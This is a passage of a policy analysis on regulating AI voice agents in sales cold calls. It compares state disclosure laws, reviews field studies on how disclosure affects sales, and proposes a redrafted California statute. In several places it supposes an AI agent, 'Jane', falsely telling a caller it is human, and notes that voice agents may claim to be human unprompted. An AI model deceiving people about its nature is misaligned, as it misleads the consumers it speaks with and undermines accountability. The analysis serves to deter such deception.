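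Several states have their own disclosure laws. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares those in Maine, New Jersey, Utah and California. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces another that California added in September. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 639* (2026) covers campaign calls. The last column below shows whether each law would require a local roofing company's AI agent to identify itself on a cold call in that state.

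| Law | When someone must disclose the AI | Would it cover the roofing company? |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | A business uses a bot that may mislead a consumer into thinking it is human | Yes |
| New Jersey | A bot takes part in selling or advertising merchandise or real estate | Uncertain |
| Utah | A consumer asks, unless the seller has already disclosed it | Only if the resident asks |
| California's bot law | The user intends to mislead someone about the bot's identity in order to deceive them and encourage a sale | Only if the state can prove that intent |
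| California AB 1609 | A large business's customer service chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person | No; the business must have revenue above $500 million |
| Louisiana | A campaign call uses AI and a public figure's voice | No |

*FEND* cites California's bot law as requiring automated callers to identify themselves, but the law's conditions about intent make it much narrower. As first enacted, it was also limited to bots that communicate online.

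AB 1609 is stronger because it flatly prohibits a large business from representing a customer service chatbot as human. It also covers prospective customers, but whether someone counts as a Californian depends on the customer's account address. A household that gets a cold call may not have an account, so even large companies could argue that the law doesn't apply.

Federal law against deceptive business practices may fill some of these gaps. DLA Piper says this law requires disclosure if the AI's presence is unexpected and "material", meaning likely to affect a consumer's decision. Field experiments on sales calls are good evidence about whether an AI's presence affects those decisions.

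### What disclosure does to a call

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't disclose what they were sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who were told were curt and thought the chatbot knew less and cared less.

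The calls followed a tight structure, and few people in 2019 had talked to a capable AI. Customers with more AI experience reacted less strongly, so the effect may be smaller now.

A newer study found a much smaller effect, though it measured something different. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied calls from an AI dispatcher to 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform. They found that disclosing the AI's identity at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The drivers already used the platform and might want the work, so they had more reason to listen than a stranger would.

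Whether disclosure would bring employees back depends on how much it reduces sales. An operator at $20 an hour costs about 33 cents a minute, while the voice agent in the earlier example costs 10 cents. If an undisclosed agent sells as well as an employee, a disclosed agent is cheaper per sale only if it keeps at least 30% of those sales. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the disclosed agent kept about 20%, so the employee would be the better choice. If sales fell by only 11%, the agent would still be far cheaper.

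Disclosure could also increase the number of calls. To make up for an 80% drop in sales, the company would have to place five times as many calls. Some companies would give up, but one that pays little per call might dial more people instead. A legislature that cares mainly about volume shouldn't rely on disclosure.

The law needs to specify when the notice must be given. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing late in the call reduced the damage to sales, so a company has a reason to wait until the resident is interested. A company can also soften an early notice by making the agent sound more human. Xu and colleagues' dispatcher got more responses when it used interjections and filler words, even after it had disclosed that it was AI. The state laws above allow an agent to do the same.

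Other recent studies provide less evidence about how disclosure affects telephone calls. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), the website sales agents told every visitor that they were AI, so there was no comparison group without disclosure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two notices on people who discussed policy with a chatbot. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. The other notice, an AI label, added little information because 98% of those who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI.

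The study also found that 29.5% of the 509 people who saw no label later reported having seen one. If residents remember telephone notices as badly, the state can't rely on their memories to establish whether an agent identified itself, and will need a recording or the agent's logs.

### Callers who lie

A disclosure duty would make cases against ordinary businesses simpler, even though many fraudsters would ignore it. The state would have to prove only that Jane was an AI and didn't say so, and wouldn't have to argue about whether her voice was "natural".

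The state's case is even stronger if Jane falsely claims to be a person. Suppose an investigator answers a call on a test line, asks whether Jane is a person, and records a yes. The company then can't argue that the listener misjudged an ambiguous voice. If the supplier's logs show that its software generated the answer, the recording and the logs prove a false statement, which also supports a claim of deception.

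The logs are still essential, because the denial alone doesn't prove that Jane was an AI. It also doesn't prove that the company meant to lie, since a voice agent may claim to be human without being told to. The law should therefore make the company responsible for a false answer whether or not anyone planned it.

The penalty also has to exceed what the company gains by hiding the AI. Suppose an undisclosed AI agent makes 30,000 calls a day and 100 sales, each worth $500 in profit. If disclosure would lose 80 of those sales, hiding the AI earns the company an extra $40,000 a day, or about $1.33 a call. If Minnesota's $50,000 maximum is read as a limit on the whole case, it would cancel the gain from little more than one day of calls. A penalty of $500 a call would make hiding the AI unprofitable if the company expected to pay it on more than one call in 375.

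Detection software wouldn't make the duty unnecessary. *FEND* argues that inferring what a caller should volunteer could make non-disclosure seem normal.

### Consent, names and limits

Pennsylvania now requires written consent before a sales robocall. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the resident must sign an agreement that gives the telephone number and clearly mentions robocalls, and the seller can't make consent a condition of purchase. Spoken consent is no longer enough, so having a live person introduce the call can't make it lawful. The state can seek up to $1,000 per violation, or $3,000 if the consumer is 60 or older.

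This is the simplest rule to check once the state knows that a call was automated, because the company either has a signed agreement or doesn't. It also protects people before the phone rings, which an introduction can't do. But it bans all automated cold calls, even if an employee introduces each one.

States shouldn't assume that the federal consent requirement will always cover the same calls, because the FCC can create exemptions. The FCC seems unlikely to grant Club for Growth's request for a political-call exemption soon. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reports that an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to move the request toward an order. But a later FCC could decide differently.

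Naming a responsible person for each campaign is cheaper. The telephone provider could keep the name on file, along with the customer details that the FCC has proposed collecting. A manager who has signed for a campaign can't easily claim that nobody knew an AI was making the introductions. This wouldn't limit calls, though. A company could also name a junior employee who knows little, so the law should require the named person to have the authority to stop the campaign.

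LegiList's *SB 2209* describes a state bill that went further but did not become law. The bill would have required a business to keep, for 24 months, the legal name, any false name, home address, telephone number and job title of each person who made its sales calls. This is a useful model for recording who spoke, although an investigator rarely needs an operator's home address.

Tennessee limits call volume directly. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 2408* (2026) prohibits a company from using an automated dialing system and an artificial or prerecorded voice to make more than 10,000 sales calls a month to households. A company that makes at least 500 of these calls a month must send its call counts to a state commission every six months. Both houses passed the bill without a dissenting vote (TCPAWorld's *Tennessee's New Solicitation Oversight Law* (2026)), and it took effect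 on July 1.

The limit is strict enough that one operator giving 840 introductions a shift would reach 10,000 in 12 working days, and the roofing company's 30,000 calls a day would pass it by early afternoon on the first day. But the minimum penalty is $1,000 "per violation", and it is unclear from the text whether each extra call is a violation or the whole month counts as one. For 20,000 extra calls, the minimum could be $20 million or $1,000. A company might also divide its calls among several affiliates, each with its own limit. Another state that copies the law should specify how violations are counted and whether affiliates share a limit.

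A charge per call would be more flexible. In the earlier example, replacing operators with voice agents saved $2,333 on 30,000 answered calls, so a charge of about 8 cents per answered call would cancel the saving. But it wouldn't restore the practical limit of having to recruit and supervise people.

The remaining option is to use evidence other than the voice to prove that a human is speaking. This isn't ready for a general rule, because credentials don't show who spoke and call centers haven't adopted the microphones that might show it. A legislature could accept such proof without requiring it.

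### Whether to keep a human requirement

The best reasons to keep requiring a live person are to hold someone responsible and to limit the number of calls. A named manager can answer for the campaign, but an operator is usually better able to say what happened on a particular call. However, operators help only if investigators can find them, and some will do as they are told.

A live-person requirement limits call volume without making legislators guess the right number, because each extra call takes more of someone's time, whether the company is large or small. A fixed limit on calls is easier to enforce, since counting them is simpler than proving whether a person or an AI introduced each call. A state worried about very large campaigns could use both.

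The first argument against a human requirement is that it would burden useful services. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* reports a field experiment on 70,000 job applicants, in which those interviewed by AI voice agents were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by human recruiters. When applicants had a choice, nearly four in five picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A law requiring a recruiter to introduce every such interview would add cost and might help nobody.

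But job applicants can agree to an AI interview when they apply, just as truck drivers can agree to automated dispatch calls when they join a platform. If the law accepts that agreement, these calls need no human introduction. The rule then mostly burdens companies and groups that want to call strangers, the callers it was meant to slow down.

AB 1609 takes a middle position by letting customers ask for a human instead of requiring one at the start. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized an earlier version, which gave businesses five minutes to connect the customer. The final law requires businesses to make a good-faith effort to do so within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment. This may work for a customer with a billing problem, but someone who didn't want the call won't wait 15 minutes to complain.

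People who speak through synthetic voices have the strongest objection to a rule based on how a voice sounds, because it excludes them. Lawmakers can avoid this by basing the rule on who controls the conversation.

### A redraft of section 2874

The example rule below replaces "natural voice" with a definition based on the person's identity and control of the call. No one has introduced it as a bill.

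> (a) In this section:
>
> (1) "Automated speech" means speech that equipment plays from a recording or generates, including with artificial intelligence. It does not include words that a live person speaks, or that a live person with a speech or hearing disability writes or selects for a device to speak.
>
> (2) "Live person" means a human being who, while communicating with the person called, takes part in no other call, receives everything the person called says, decides how to respond, and can end the call.
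>
> (3) "Caller" includes a business or organization for which someone else places the call.
>
> (b) A caller may use automated speech on a call it places only after a live person has:
>
> (1) given a name that the caller can match to that live person;
>
> (2) stated the nature of the call and the name, address, and telephone number of any business or organization represented;
>
> (3) stated whether a recording or artificial intelligence will speak next; and
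>
> (4) asked for and received consent to continue.
>
> (c) If the person called asks whether a speaker is human, the caller shall ensure that the answer is true.
>
> (d) The caller shall keep, for 24 months, a record of each announcement that includes the live person's legal name and any working name, the number called, the start and end times, and the answer to the request for consent. In a civil case, if the caller cannot produce the record, the court shall presume that no live person made the announcement unless the caller proves otherwise.
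>
> (e) Subdivision (b) does not apply to a caller that uses automated speech on 20 or fewer calls a day, if that speech begins by stating that it is automated and for whom the call is made.
>
> (f) Each call that violates this section is a separate violation.

Subdivision (b) closes the gap for conversational AI because it covers generated speech as well as recordings. It also requires consent, while the present section only requires the caller to ask for it. The legislature would need to change sections 2871 to 2873 to match, so that the existing exemptions and the option of prior agreement still work. It should also keep the duty to disconnect when either side ends the call.

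The record doesn't include audio, because California generally prohibits recording a confidential call unless everyone agrees. Operators can use a working name with strangers, but an investigator can find out who they are. The presumption in subdivision (d) removes the advantage of keeping no records. It applies only in civil cases because a prosecutor normally has to prove every part of a crime.

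The exception for 20 calls a day would let an AI assistant book a table or compare plumbers' prices. It depends on the number of calls, not their subject, which should make it easier to defend under the First Amendment. It would relax the present rule slightly, since a small business could play 20 recordings a day without an employee. The figure of 20 is a judgment, and a legislature might reasonably choose 10 or 50.

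Subdivision (f) follows the Vermont bill, which makes each call a separate violation. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists California's current penalty as up to $500 per violation, which would match the TCPA's basic damages for each call.

A company would probably challenge the redraft on the ground that a voice agent, unlike earlier machines, can recognize a refusal. The legislature should therefore explain that it wants to limit the number of calls, and provide that subdivisions (c) and (d) survive if a court strikes out the human introduction. In that case, subdivision (d) would need to require a record of who or what spoke, since there might be no live person to name.

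### Three calls under the redraft

Suppose the roofing company's AI operator introduces itself as Jane, makes every disclosure and gets a yes. The call is unlawful because Jane isn't human, whether a recording follows or Jane continues the conversation. If the company says that Jane is an employee, the state can ask for her legal name and the record of the call. If the company has no record, it has to prove that she exists. If it invents a record, a staffing audit may expose the fabrication.

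The redraft won't catch every false record, since a company with enough real operators could have them sign for introductions that an AI gave. Investigators could identify the operators from their signatures, but would need their testimony or the AI supplier's logs to show that the records were false.

**A token supervisor.** One employee watches 50 AI conversations and can take over any of them. These calls are unlawful because the supervisor is following more than one call at a time and the AI speaks before any live person does. The company might list the supervisor as the live person on every record, but at 1,000 calls an hour, as in the earlier example, the recorded times would show the supervisor making five or six 20-second introductions at once.

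Suppose a salesperson with a speech disability calls a resident, reads a live transcript of what the resident says, and types replies that a device speaks aloud. The salesperson handles one call at a time and can hang up. This is lawful under the redraft, and no other person has to introduce the call because the salesperson's words don't count as automated speech. If the resident asks whether the caller is human, the salesperson can truthfully answer yes.

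The word "selects" allows the salesperson to use stored phrases, since typing the company's address on every call would be slow. It also creates a risk that a call center will describe its soundboard operators as disabled, though the limit of one call at a time removes most of the profit from doing so. A harder case would be software that writes every reply while the salesperson presses a key to approve it. The salesperson is deciding how to respond if they read each reply and often change it, but probably not if they approve everything within half a second.

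California can't remove the federal risk for this salesperson. The FCC considers a synthesized voice artificial, so a cold call could still cost the employer $500 under the TCPA. In 2024, the agency proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such technology, but it excluded calls that contain unsolicited advertisements. Even if the FCC had adopted it, the exemption wouldn't have covered the salesperson's cold calls offering a new roof.
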